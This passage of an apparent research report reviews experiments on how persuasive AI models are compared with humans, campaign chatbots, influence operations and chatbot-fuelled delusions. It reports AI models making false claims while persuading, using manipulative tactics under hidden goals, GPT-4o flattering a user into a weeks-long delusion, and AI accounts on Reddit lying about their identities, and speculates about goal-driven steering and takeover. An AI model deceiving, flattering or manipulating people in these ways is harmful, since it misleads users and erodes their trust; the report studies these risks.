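| 87 tournament winners | 13 practice conversations | £24 an hour, about £8 per conversation, and prizes of up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Three weeks' notice and eight paid hours of research | £30 an hour, about £8.50 per conversation, and the same prizes | 8.3 | 4.6 |
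| 19 professional canvassers | One week's notice | £140 an hour and the same prizes | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Skill and preparation help, since the debaters moved people almost twice as far as ordinary persuaders did. AI moved people about 50% farther than the debaters did.

Individuals within each group differed much less. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect for every human persuader in the first two experiments. They adjusted extreme results towards the group's average, because anyone can do very well by luck over a dozen or so conversations. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 pp, while AI averaged 13.9 pp in the same experiments. Without that adjustment, three persuaders seemed to beat the AI, but chance would have made about 16 look better if all 318 had been exactly as good as the AI.

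Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human persuader. Slightly more than half of these participants still did not support the position after talking to AI.

In the fourth experiment, people could donate from a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Most of AI's advantage came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with AI than with the canvassers, but those who gave donated 12.9 pence more on average. Canvassers presumably do most of their work face to face, so they may have been less skilled at persuading people by typing.

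Of these participants, 2,782 rated the policies again a median of ten months after their conversations. As mentioned earlier, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which is too small to distinguish from zero, leaving AI 1.5 pp ahead. Hackenburg and colleagues published plans for their main analyses before collecting the data, but not for this follow-up analysis.

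A shorter follow-up suggests that much of the loss comes early. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained after a month. The two studies used different models and issues, so their figures do not show precisely how persuasion fades over time. But a persuader who wanted someone to keep a new opinion would probably have to talk to them repeatedly, and researchers do not yet know whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

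### What gave AI its lead

Hackenburg and colleagues tried to help the human debaters catch up by bringing 43 of them back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could use it to argue with the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Coaching raised their average effect by only 1.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so it may not have helped at all.

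The gap closed in the same experiment when some participants talked to an AI that had to write messages about as short as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before replying | Checkable claims per conversation | Gap to unrestricted AI (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 seconds | About 3 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | About 5 | 4.1 |
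| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | About 12 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | About 37 | – |

The uncoached debaters trailed the AI by 6.0 pp. This is more than the 4.6 pp given earlier because it compares them only with the AI in their own experiment, which did slightly better than AI did across all three experiments. Coaching cut the debaters' deficit from 6.0 pp to 4.1 pp. When the AI had to write like a human, its lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 pp (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

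People talked to the slower AI for as many turns as to the fast one and did not get bored with it. But they rated the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale. They rated how well it understood them only about 7 points lower, and they found it more human.

The researchers assigned participants to the slow AI at random, so this is good evidence that throughput matters. They think faster writers are more persuasive because they can fit in more factual claims. The average number of claims accounts for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across the 13 combinations of persuader and experiment they compared. This evidence is weaker because the combinations also differed in many other ways.

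One result in the table doesn't fit this explanation well. The slow AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. Humans may have been slightly more persuasive than AI for the same number of claims. An analysis that adjusted for the number of claims put them 1.4 pp ahead, although the interval (−0.1 to 3.0) just includes zero.

Nobody knows why more claims would persuade better. Each may add a little, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. A long list is also more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular person. If that is the reason, the AI succeeds by making many arguments rather than by knowing which one will work, like a scammer who writes to a million people because he cannot tell which of them would pay. Long, instant replies may also leave people less time to think of objections.

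### Whether throughput counts as intelligence

A difference in writing speed alone is not a difference in intelligence, because writing speed is not learning, prediction or planning. Bostrom would object that speed can matter as much as quality, since one kind of superintelligence he describes is a mind like a human's that runs much faster. Producing 37 relevant claims in 15 minutes on whatever the other person brings up also takes wide knowledge, and speed without that knowledge would not persuade anyone.

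But people might get much of the same advantage without being more intelligent. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to stop participants from using AI, and the human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A debater with a file of prepared paragraphs, or with ten researchers supplying her with material, might have come much closer to 294 words per message. If so, AI's lead is more like the advantage of having a large staff than of having a superior mind. An experiment could test this quite easily.

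The tie at human speed suggests that the AI was skilled but not superhuman. It matched coached debaters who had done about 16 hours of paid research on topics they had chosen, and it had about twice the effect of an ordinary person. If it had also been much better at judging what to say to each individual, it should have beaten the debaters when both had about 55 words per message. The confidence interval allows an AI advantage of at most about 1.6 percentage points.

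There is no sign in the data so far that a more intelligent system uses each sentence better, though it might well do so. A defender of superpersuasion could fairly reply that 55 words leave little room for brilliance, and that these models had instructions to supply information, which suits long messages. Training a model to persuade in short messages might produce a different result.

Throughput also has a limit, however intelligent the persuader is, because the target has to read what it writes. The unrestricted AI wrote 294 words a message over about six and a half turns, or some 1,900 words per conversation, which an average adult takes around eight minutes to read. An AI that wrote ten times as much would gain little unless people also stayed longer or read faster.

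### Whether more capable models persuade better

*The levers of political persuasion* provides better evidence of how fast AI persuasion is improving than the contest with debaters, which measured it at only one time. Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 AI models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. They compared the models by compute, the amount of calculation used in their basic training. Compute is a rough guide to how capable a model is.

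A tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of 1.59 percentage points in persuasive effect. The leading models of early 2025 had an effect of about 10.6 points, and if the trend held, doubling that would take nearly five million times as much compute. The relationship was clearest among models the researchers had adapted for conversation in the same way. Among models that companies had prepared for public use, the gain was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85.

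These companies' models also differ in their post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to have used the same amount of compute, had effects of 8.6 and 11.8 percentage points. The more persuasive version beat GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are thought to have used several times as much compute. Post-training made models up to 51% more persuasive in these experiments.

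One post-training method directly tests the value of prediction. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. The persuader then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary similarly practised on a model of human choice. Choosing replies by predicted effect made freely available models more persuasive by 2.3 pp, from a base of 7.3 pp, and made a small model at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. With the companies' models, the gain was only about 0.6 pp, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. Training a model to imitate 9,000 successful conversations had no detectable effect.

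Personalization helped even less. In some conversations, the AI was given the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and sometimes also details such as age and party. This added 0.43 pp on average, and no version added more than 1 pp. Personalization can help only if different arguments work on different people, so the small gain suggests that people respond to much the same arguments, at least on political questions. If so, understanding one person's mind better would add little persuasive power. But most of these participants had nothing at stake, and a persuader who knew someone's debts or secrets might gain much more from personalization.

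Instructions mattered more than personal details. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Two methods that psychologists have recommended, appealing to the listener's moral values and deep canvassing, which relies on patient questioning, did worse than the simple instruction. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a persuader combining the most effective model, instructions and training could shift opinions by 15.9 percentage points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed.

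The methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 78% of the time under other instructions but only 62% when it was told to use facts and evidence. The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, since telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. Participants in the later experiments with debaters were also poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had made things up.

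Accuracy matters more when most of the facts support one side. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Instructing them to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies, presumably because few accurate claims support a false theory. A later correction also reversed the increase in belief.

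Newer models seem more persuasive than older ones, though not in step with their general ability. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models from 2025 on 19,145 people. The topics were the American minimum wage and cheaper college tuition for immigrants without legal status. On tuition, AI raised support by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. An older chatbot had hardly outperformed a teacher's video in the earlier comparison, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the newer models are more persuasive. That seems likely, but the chatbots wrote a median of 614 words, several times as many as anyone could say in a 30-to-60-second video.

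Their second experiment compared four companies' models.

| Model | Average effect (pp) | With a plain instruction to persuade | With an instruction to use facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Grok 4 came last, even though its maker had reported that it scored twice as high on a very hard test of expert knowledge as a leading OpenAI model from a few months earlier. Telling GPT-5 to use facts almost halved its effect, although the same instruction had worked very well before. Without that instruction, GPT-5 often urged people to act, for example by calling their state representative. Across all the models, conversations with more of this advice had larger effects, while named sources and numbers made no clear difference. It is uncertain whether the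 advice caused the larger effects, because a chatbot may suggest calling a politician only once the person seems to be starting to agree.

These results count against the idea that facts always persuade best. They are easier to reconcile with the idea that writing more helps, since the chatbots, whatever their instructions, wrote about 11 words for every word a participant wrote. None of the experiments described so far used a model released after May 2026, and AI has become much more capable since then. If the trend with compute still holds, that alone should have made AI somewhat more persuasive, but new post-training methods could have increased its persuasiveness much more.

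### Steering answers and small sums of money

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used a quiz in which following bad advice, unlike changing an opinion on immigration, cost people money. Quiz takers answered ten questions, each with two possible answers, and earned a reward for being right. A persuader, either a person or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chatted with them about each question. The persuader had to argue for the wrong answer on about half of the questions, chosen at random. Human persuaders also earned money when they succeeded.

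Quiz takers got 70.2% of the questions right when working alone, 62.4% when a human argued for the wrong answer, and 55.1% when Claude did. Claude therefore lowered their accuracy by about 15 percentage points, and a human persuader by about eight. Most people still avoided the wrong answer, though knowing that their partner might be unhelpful probably protected them somewhat.

Claude's influence also faded during the quiz. It started about 13 percentage points more persuasive than the humans, but this lead shrank by about one point with each question, which would leave it about four points ahead by the tenth. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. People who had remained confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it followed its advice less often afterwards. Human persuaders did not lose influence in the same situation. Cai and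 Wang's players never met the same partner twice, but here some people seem to have started discounting what the AI told them over ten questions together.

In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 was not clearly better than human persuaders overall, though it was better at promoting wrong answers. This comparison is weaker because it reused the human persuaders from the first experiment.

Liu and colleagues suspect that Claude's confident tone helped, because it used words like "completely" and "totally" more than human persuaders did, and people complied more with persuaders who used such words. But DeepSeek used them even more than Claude and was less persuasive. In the contest with debaters, AI used fewer of them than the humans and still won. The amount of text fits the results of both contests better. In the quiz, Claude wrote about 70 words per question and human persuaders about 14, although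 Liu and colleagues' analysis did not clearly show that the extra words made Claude more persuasive.

If superior minds had a special talent for manipulation, an AI that tried to manipulate people should do better than one that merely argued. Google DeepMind tested this with Gemini 3 Pro in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers gave the AI a hidden goal, such as getting people to prefer a risky investment fund. They also told one version of the AI to use manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and false promises, and told another not to deceive anyone. A comparison group read one-sided information cards.

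In the conversations about public policy, the AI used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to and in 8.8% when it was not. Yet the two versions changed opinions on policy about equally often, and both did better than the cards. Manipulation had a detectable advantage in only a few comparisons, such as getting people to switch their preference between two food supplements. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, perhaps because people recognised them or because the AI turned to them when it was already failing to persuade.

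Participants could also commit small amounts of what they believed was real money by donating to a campaign, investing a bonus or ordering a trial of a supplement. Investments were the only topic on which AI reliably beat the cards at getting people to do this. On supplements, the AI that was told not to deceive was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. The supplement cards included what looked like reviews from other users, which may be more convincing than anything a chatbot says about its own recommendation. The experiment had no human persuaders, so it cannot show whether AI manipulates people better than a person would.

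### Why the results differ

Although AI persuaders did better than humans in many of these experiments, a review of earlier evidence found almost no average difference between them. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants in total. On average, AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals vary), with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

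The studies behind the average differ widely. Hölbling and colleagues included models as old as GPT-3. They stopped searching for studies in May 2025, so they included no models as recent as those that beat the debaters. Seven of their 12 comparisons used single messages instead of conversations. Tadepalli attributes the later results to better models and live conversation.

AI's advantage over people in conversation probably comes from how much it can write in the time available. A person can spend all afternoon on a 200-word message about vaccines, and the reader sees the same amount of text whether a person or an AI wrote it. In a live chat, a person has about a minute and a half to reply. A persuader that is about as skilled as a person but much faster should therefore draw with people on single messages and beat them in conversation. In *The levers of political persuasion*, talking to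 a model was 41–52% more persuasive than reading a message it had written.

Hölbling and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of model, format and topic statistically. They estimated that conversation is more persuasive than other formats, but also that the GPT-3 family is more persuasive than the GPT-4 family, which is hard to believe. Their 12 comparisons are too few to separate the three effects reliably.

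The human persuasion that AI was compared with varied across studies as much as the AI did. Ordinary people recruited online were much easier to beat than debaters, and a short campaign video, unlike a live persuader, can't answer questions. The studies also measured different outcomes. A shift of 12.9 points in average agreement differs from a 12.9 percentage point rise in the share of people who support a policy, because someone can move from 20 to 40 on the agreement scale and still be opposed. It therefore makes little sense to rank AI models or persuaders by comparing such figures across studies.

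### Costly acts and long relationships

None of these experiments asked people to give up more than a bonus of a few pounds, and the money often went to a cause they approved of, such as Save the Children. Nobody had to risk a job, break a promise or betray a colleague, as an engineer would by giving an AI a password. Much of this would be unethical to test, and Akbulut and colleagues note that researchers cannot justify doing real harm to participants to measure it.

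Small stakes make it easy to give in, so the results may overstate what AI could achieve when compliance is expensive. A first step would be to offer different participants bonuses of £1, £10 and £100 and measure how quickly AI's effect on donations shrinks. Without such a test, nobody knows whether an AI that gets 21 pence more out of the average person could also get their savings. Romance scammers have talked people out of their savings, but usually after weeks of contact and with the help of a fake investment website.

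These experiments also involved strangers who talked for about 15 minutes. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks AI probably does not yet beat professionals outside the laboratory. Many of AI's rivals there would be friends, doctors and colleagues whom the target already trusts, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that AI's lead over strangers may not extend to such people.

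However, an AI could build trust of its own. In the quiz, Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time, so people had plenty of chances to notice it was unreliable. An assistant that had given somebody good advice every day for a year, and then lied once about something important, would be much harder to catch.

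## Getting attention and trust outside the laboratory

Every political campaign can rent the kind of AI model that beat champion debaters in paid experiments, yet by late 2026 AI persuasion had not obviously affected real politics. That autumn, three writers tried to explain why. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026), an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still.

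Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, guesses that current AI is between a median person and a median professional at persuasion. This estimate is lower than the experiments suggest, partly because Linch also counts skills such as capturing attention and building relationships, and trusts an overall impression of AI's real-world effects more than a few contrived experiments. Tadepalli, the most definite of the three, says that persuasion in studies does not translate into persuasion in the world.

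Simon and Linch disagree less about the facts than about whether the situation could change. Simon expects the obstacles to last for the foreseeable future, whereas Linch suspects that nobody has yet used the newest models to their full ability. A more intelligent persuader may gain little if the main obstacle is getting people's attention, but it could gain a lot if the obstacle is that campaigns still use AI badly.

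### Chatbots that text voters

Chatbots that text voters are the closest political equivalent to the laboratory conversations, but very few voters reply. Tadepalli, citing CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, gives a response rate of 1.7% for one campaign in the 2026 midterm elections. Other campaigns had similar response rates. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) describes a chatbot that a liberal group used to text undecided voters. NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* gives figures from Vector Political, which runs such chatbots, and TelcoNews gives figures from two other suppliers.

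The last two columns of this table apply the product formula from the start of the report, using the laboratory's average effect of 12.9 pp and the 1.9 pp that remained months later.

| Campaign or company | People or texts | Replies | Average shift across all targets (pp) | Shift that lasts (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign cited by Tadepalli | – | 1.7% | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Wisconsin court election | 1.1 million people | Over 10,000 (0.9%) | 0.12 | 0.02 |
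| Vector Political | 2.5 million texts | 20,000–30,000 (0.8–1.2%) | 0.10–0.15 | 0.02 |
| Washington-focused campaign | Nearly 71,000 texts | 2% | 0.26 | 0.04 |

In the first row, 0.017 × 12.9 is 0.22, and 0.017 × 1.9 is 0.03. The 1.7% already combines the share of targets the texts reached with the share who engaged. If each percentage point of agreement produced a one-point shift in votes, a 0.22-point shift would be about 2,200 votes per million people texted, enough to decide only a very close election.

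Most of the assumptions behind these numbers favor the chatbot. One is that everyone who replied had a conversation as long and effective as those in the laboratory, though a reply may just be "stop". Another is that voters' opinions of a candidate are as easy to change as paid volunteers' opinions of a policy were. Tadepalli reports that only 10–20% of those who replied stayed for an hour or more. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political gave NPR the same range for people who exchange ten or more texts, which can take much less time. If the chatbot affected only these people, the average shift would be 0.02–0.04 pp before any of it faded.

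The last column may be too pessimistic, because a voter who gets a text the week before polling day has days rather than months to forget it. The formula also leaves out anyone who read the text without replying. Santalucia says that 5–10% of people respond, much higher than his totals suggest. Both figures could be right if each person received several texts.

Even a perfect persuader, moving every replier from total opposition to total support, would produce an average shift of only 1.7 percentage points through this channel. A campaign might gain more by raising the reply rate, for example by texting people who know the candidate.

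But the reply rate mostly measures how people respond to texts written by humans, not by AI. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told NPR that a human writes and sends the first text in almost all cases, and the AI takes over only when someone answers. The 98.3% who did not reply had therefore probably never seen anything the AI wrote. A more intelligent system that also wrote the first text, and chose whom to send it to and when, might do better, but it would still be competing with many other messages. One woman in Cleveland told NPR that she sometimes got five political texts a day and could not tell who was sending them.

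Campaigns sometimes use the chatbots for purposes other than persuasion. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who is "personally pretty against AI", told CBS News that he used one to make people feel listened to.

The cost of reaching people also limits how much a campaign can save by using AI. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, with this cost included, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The conversation itself costs almost nothing, but even if it were free and twice as persuasive, the campaign would still have to pay to find people willing to have it.

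### AI adverts and the midterm polls

Reported campaign spending was far higher on AI-generated adverts than on chatbots. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counted at least 164 such adverts by early September. By November, spending on them had reached $187 million, more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 elections, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for 90% of the adverts, and the Republicans lost badly.

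Tadepalli treats this as evidence against AI persuasion, but an advert made with AI differs from an AI that argues. The AI replaces the film crew, and the viewer gets a short video they can't argue with. Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use the technology. The Democrat James Talarico, one of the candidates who appeared most often in deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings), won his Senate race in Texas.

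Tadepalli's main argument is that if AI messages were changing minds, voters should have swung late towards whichever side sent most of them, and the polls would have missed part of that swing. Republicans sent most of the messages, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This inference has several problems. An advert that changed minds in September would already have affected the October polls, so only a very late effect would make the polls wrong. The Republicans might also have lost by more without the adverts. And polls are too inaccurate to detect effects as small as those in the table. Since 1998 they have typically missed by about 2.8 points in one direction or the other (Morris, 2026, *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*), which is more than ten times 0.22.

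Pollsters also have better explanations for the error. Morris, who runs polls, thinks most of it came from wrong guesses about who would vote. In his September and October polls, people who said they would definitely vote favoured the Democrats by 15.2 points, and the party was on course to win by about 14. Among Donald Trump's 2024 voters who definitely meant to vote again, 9% planned to back the Democrats, and 7% of Trump's voters actually did. Both differences slightly favour the Republicans, as Tadepalli's test requires, but they are small enough to be noise. Kellner (2026), in *Where America's pollsters got the mid-terms wrong*, attributes about half the error to young voters, who swung to the Democrats more than any other age group.

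The election makes it unlikely that AI adverts moved voters by five or ten points, but we can't tell from it whether they had a small effect or none. A campaign could find out by texting a random half of its list and comparing how the two halves voted or answered a later survey. Researchers have tested human canvassers this way for years.

### Fake accounts with no audience

Governments that run covert propaganda campaigns have strong motives and few scruples, and they have used ChatGPT since at least 2024. OpenAI publishes reports on the campaigns it catches, and Tadepalli notes that none of the five in the first report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. Many of them used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

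Later reports describe similar failures. In June 2026 OpenAI described a Chinese operation that tried to turn Americans against new data centres by playing on worries about energy prices. Although the operation had an AI model that could write fluently at any hour, OpenAI found no sign that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond the operation's own activity.

The reports cover only operations that OpenAI detected, and the most successful ones may be the hardest to detect. They also measure success by how widely content spread, which could miss an operation that befriended a single official. Still, hundreds of fluent fake accounts attracted no readers, which suggests that poor writing was not what held earlier propagandists back.

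Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators of one Russian operation set up a fake research centre in Latin America and recruited local people to do research. OpenAI believes these employees did not know whom they were working for. Much of what the centre published was their original work, not AI-generated text. The operators got this work by offering people jobs and hiding who was behind them, without having to win any arguments.

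### How people guard against bad information

Dan Sperber and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that people have mental habits that protect them from being misinformed. If listeners were easy to fool, speakers would exploit them until listening stopped being worthwhile. So people consider whether a speaker knows the subject and means well, and they check the message against what they already believe. Hugo Mercier, one of those colleagues, argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that most attempts at mass persuasion fail because of these checks.

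An intelligence gap should weaken people's ability to evaluate arguments more than their ability to notice suspicious requests. A person may be unable to find the flaw in a clever argument but can still notice that a stranger is asking for a password. Mercier also argues that people who cannot evaluate a message tend to fall back on what they already thought. If he is right, a target who feels outmatched may become harder to persuade.

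Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how well people check a speaker who keeps misleading them. Participants answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI for up to five minutes each and could change their answers. In the first four discussions, one version of the AI always argued for the right answer, another always argued for the wrong one, and a third argued for the right answer half the time. The researchers used the fifth discussion to measure how much influence the AI still had.

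| | AI that had always been right | AI that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants saw the correct answer after each discussion | Persuaded 67% of the time | Persuaded 21% of the time |
| Participants did not see the correct answers | Persuaded 38% of the time | Persuaded 48% of the time |

People who didn't have the correct answers could not tell the always-wrong AI from the always-right one, and the two were about equally persuasive. When people had the answers, they quickly became sceptical. Trust started high and fell when the AI turned out to be wrong, so a good record mostly preserved the trust people had at the start.

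Jones and colleagues chose puzzles that people find hard. In a trial run, students got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing, so people had little knowledge to check the AI's arguments against. People know more about their own jobs than about these puzzles, and an engineer would probably know that handing over a password was wrong without being told. But many questions people ask an AI are like the puzzles, and nobody gives them the correct answer five minutes later.

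In another experiment, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. A good record also helped the AI advisers more than the human ones. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. People who said in a questionnaire that they enjoy thinking hard were best at resisting.

People may also argue back less when they think they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but an AI wrote all the replies and argued against the participant's initial opinion. Those who believed it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

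Tomaino's explanation is that people see no point in trying to change a machine's mind. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments described earlier, students also gave in more to an extorter when they knew it was a computer, provided the game was long enough. Labels that tell people they are talking to an AI, which North Dakota and California already require for campaign texts, might therefore make some people easier to persuade. The labels could still help people who would rather not talk to a machine. Few people care much about when they exercise, though, so they may argue harder over something that matters to them.

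Most of the defences people use outside the laboratory take no skill. People can delete a text, ask a friend, or say they will think about it and never reply. Paid volunteers give up most of these options. Tadepalli also suggests that these volunteers probably don't hold their views very strongly and treat the AI as a trusted source from the start.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum's users had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and the researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash.

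Linch reports that GPT-4o's accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of the forum's users for changing people's minds. OpenAI had earlier paid contractors to rate the same model's arguments on similar topics, and it ranked at about the 78th percentile. The two tests measured different things, but the live accounts could also lie about who they were, which OpenAI's test did not reward in the same way. The AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, and readers can't check a stranger's account of his own life the way they can check a statistic.

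Linch thinks the lying makes the study more realistic, because an AI trying to take over would not follow research ethics either. That seems right, and the study counts against the view that AI persuades only people who are paid to listen. However, everyone who posted on the forum had asked strangers to change their mind, so they supplied the attention and openness that Simon thinks are hard to get. The ranking also compares the AI only with people who comment for fun, so it doesn't show how often the AI succeeded.

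### When people start the conversation

Far more people now bring questions to chatbots than reply to a campaign's texts. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter who asked Claude how to help stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican running for mayor of Los Angeles. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass. The voter had already chosen her aim and came to Claude for an answer.

Under these conditions a weak persuader can have a large effect. If a fifth of voters asked an assistant for advice and it moved each of them by 1.1 pp, the average shift across all voters would be 0.22 pp, as much as the campaign chatbot could achieve among its targets with the full laboratory effect. No campaign has such access, but the companies that run the assistants do, and so in a sense do the models. So far the advice appears mostly to serve aims users already have. Someone who wanted to change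 those aims would still face the difficulty Simon describes, but would not first have to win the user's attention.

### Delusions and attachment

Some people talk to a chatbot for far longer than any experiment lasts. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman described one case in the New York Times in August 2025. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, asked ChatGPT about pi. Over the next three weeks he talked to it for about 300 hours, some 1,200 times as long as a typical laboratory conversation. He came to believe that he had invented a new kind of mathematics that threatened internet security, and he warned government agencies about it.

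Brooks asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether all this was real, and it kept reassuring him. He was checking its claims with the same source, much like the participants who never saw the correct answers. He stopped believing it when he asked another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which told him there was almost no chance it was true.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With around 800 million weekly users at the time, that was roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people, respectively. Some of them would have been ill or lonely anyway, so these figures do not measure how many cases the chatbot caused or made worse.

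Brooks's case shows that talk alone can get a person to believe something false for weeks and act on it. It is much less clear that ChatGPT steered him, because steering requires choosing the result. Some chatbot users become convinced that they have made a scientific breakthrough, and others that the chatbot is conscious or divine. If a chatbot were pursuing a goal of its own, one would expect its users to end up doing similar things. What they come to believe seems to depend largely on what each person brought to the conversation.

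Reinforcement explains this better. A user offers an idea, the chatbot praises it, and the user comes back with a bolder one, much as a cat can train its owner to get up at five. The user's approval can also shape the chatbot. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering, and said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback. The company had in effect rewarded the model for pleasing people, and the flattery then rewarded people for coming back.

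Nearly all these users keep talking to the chatbot. That suits a company that wants people to use its product, and training on users' approval can produce this result without anyone planning it. A system that did have a goal could use the same methods, rewarding each small step towards a belief or act that served that goal. Nobody has shown that a chatbot has done this to a user over months.

People's attachment to a model has already led them to act on its behalf. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. There is no evidence that GPT-4o had tried to bring this about. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite further protests.

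## Steering through payments, defaults and limits on choice

A chatbot can influence people only through words, whereas a government or an employer can also pay them, decide what happens if they do nothing, and remove some of their options. A theorem from the 1950s quantifies how little prediction can achieve without enough effective actions.

### Why prediction needs effective actions

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He imagined a game in which a controller sees a disturbance and picks a response, and a fixed table gives the outcome of each pairing.

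Suppose a guard comes on duty each night in one of eight equally likely moods. A prisoner can always tell the guard's mood, and can either plead or joke. The guard has eight possible reactions, labelled *a* to *h*, and reaction *a* is opening the door.

| Guard's mood | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction if the prisoner pleads | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | *e* | *f* | *g* | *h* |
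| Reaction if the prisoner jokes | *b* | *a* | *d* | *c* | *f* | *e* | *h* | *g* |

If the prisoner always pleads, all eight reactions are equally likely. That is three bits of uncertainty, because one bit is a choice between two equal possibilities and three such choices give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If he pleads in the odd-numbered moods and jokes in the even-numbered ones, only *a*, *c*, *e* and *g* can happen, which leaves two bits.

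He cannot do better. Each reaction appears only once in each row, so at most two of the eight moods can lead to it, and no reaction can happen on more than a quarter of nights. The door therefore stays shut at least three nights in four, although the prisoner knows exactly how the guard will react to anything he does. In general, measured in bits:

uncertainty in the outcome ≥ uncertainty in the disturbance − variety of responses

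Here that is 3 − 1 = 2. To open the door every night, the prisoner would need at least eight different responses, and they would have to be the right ones.

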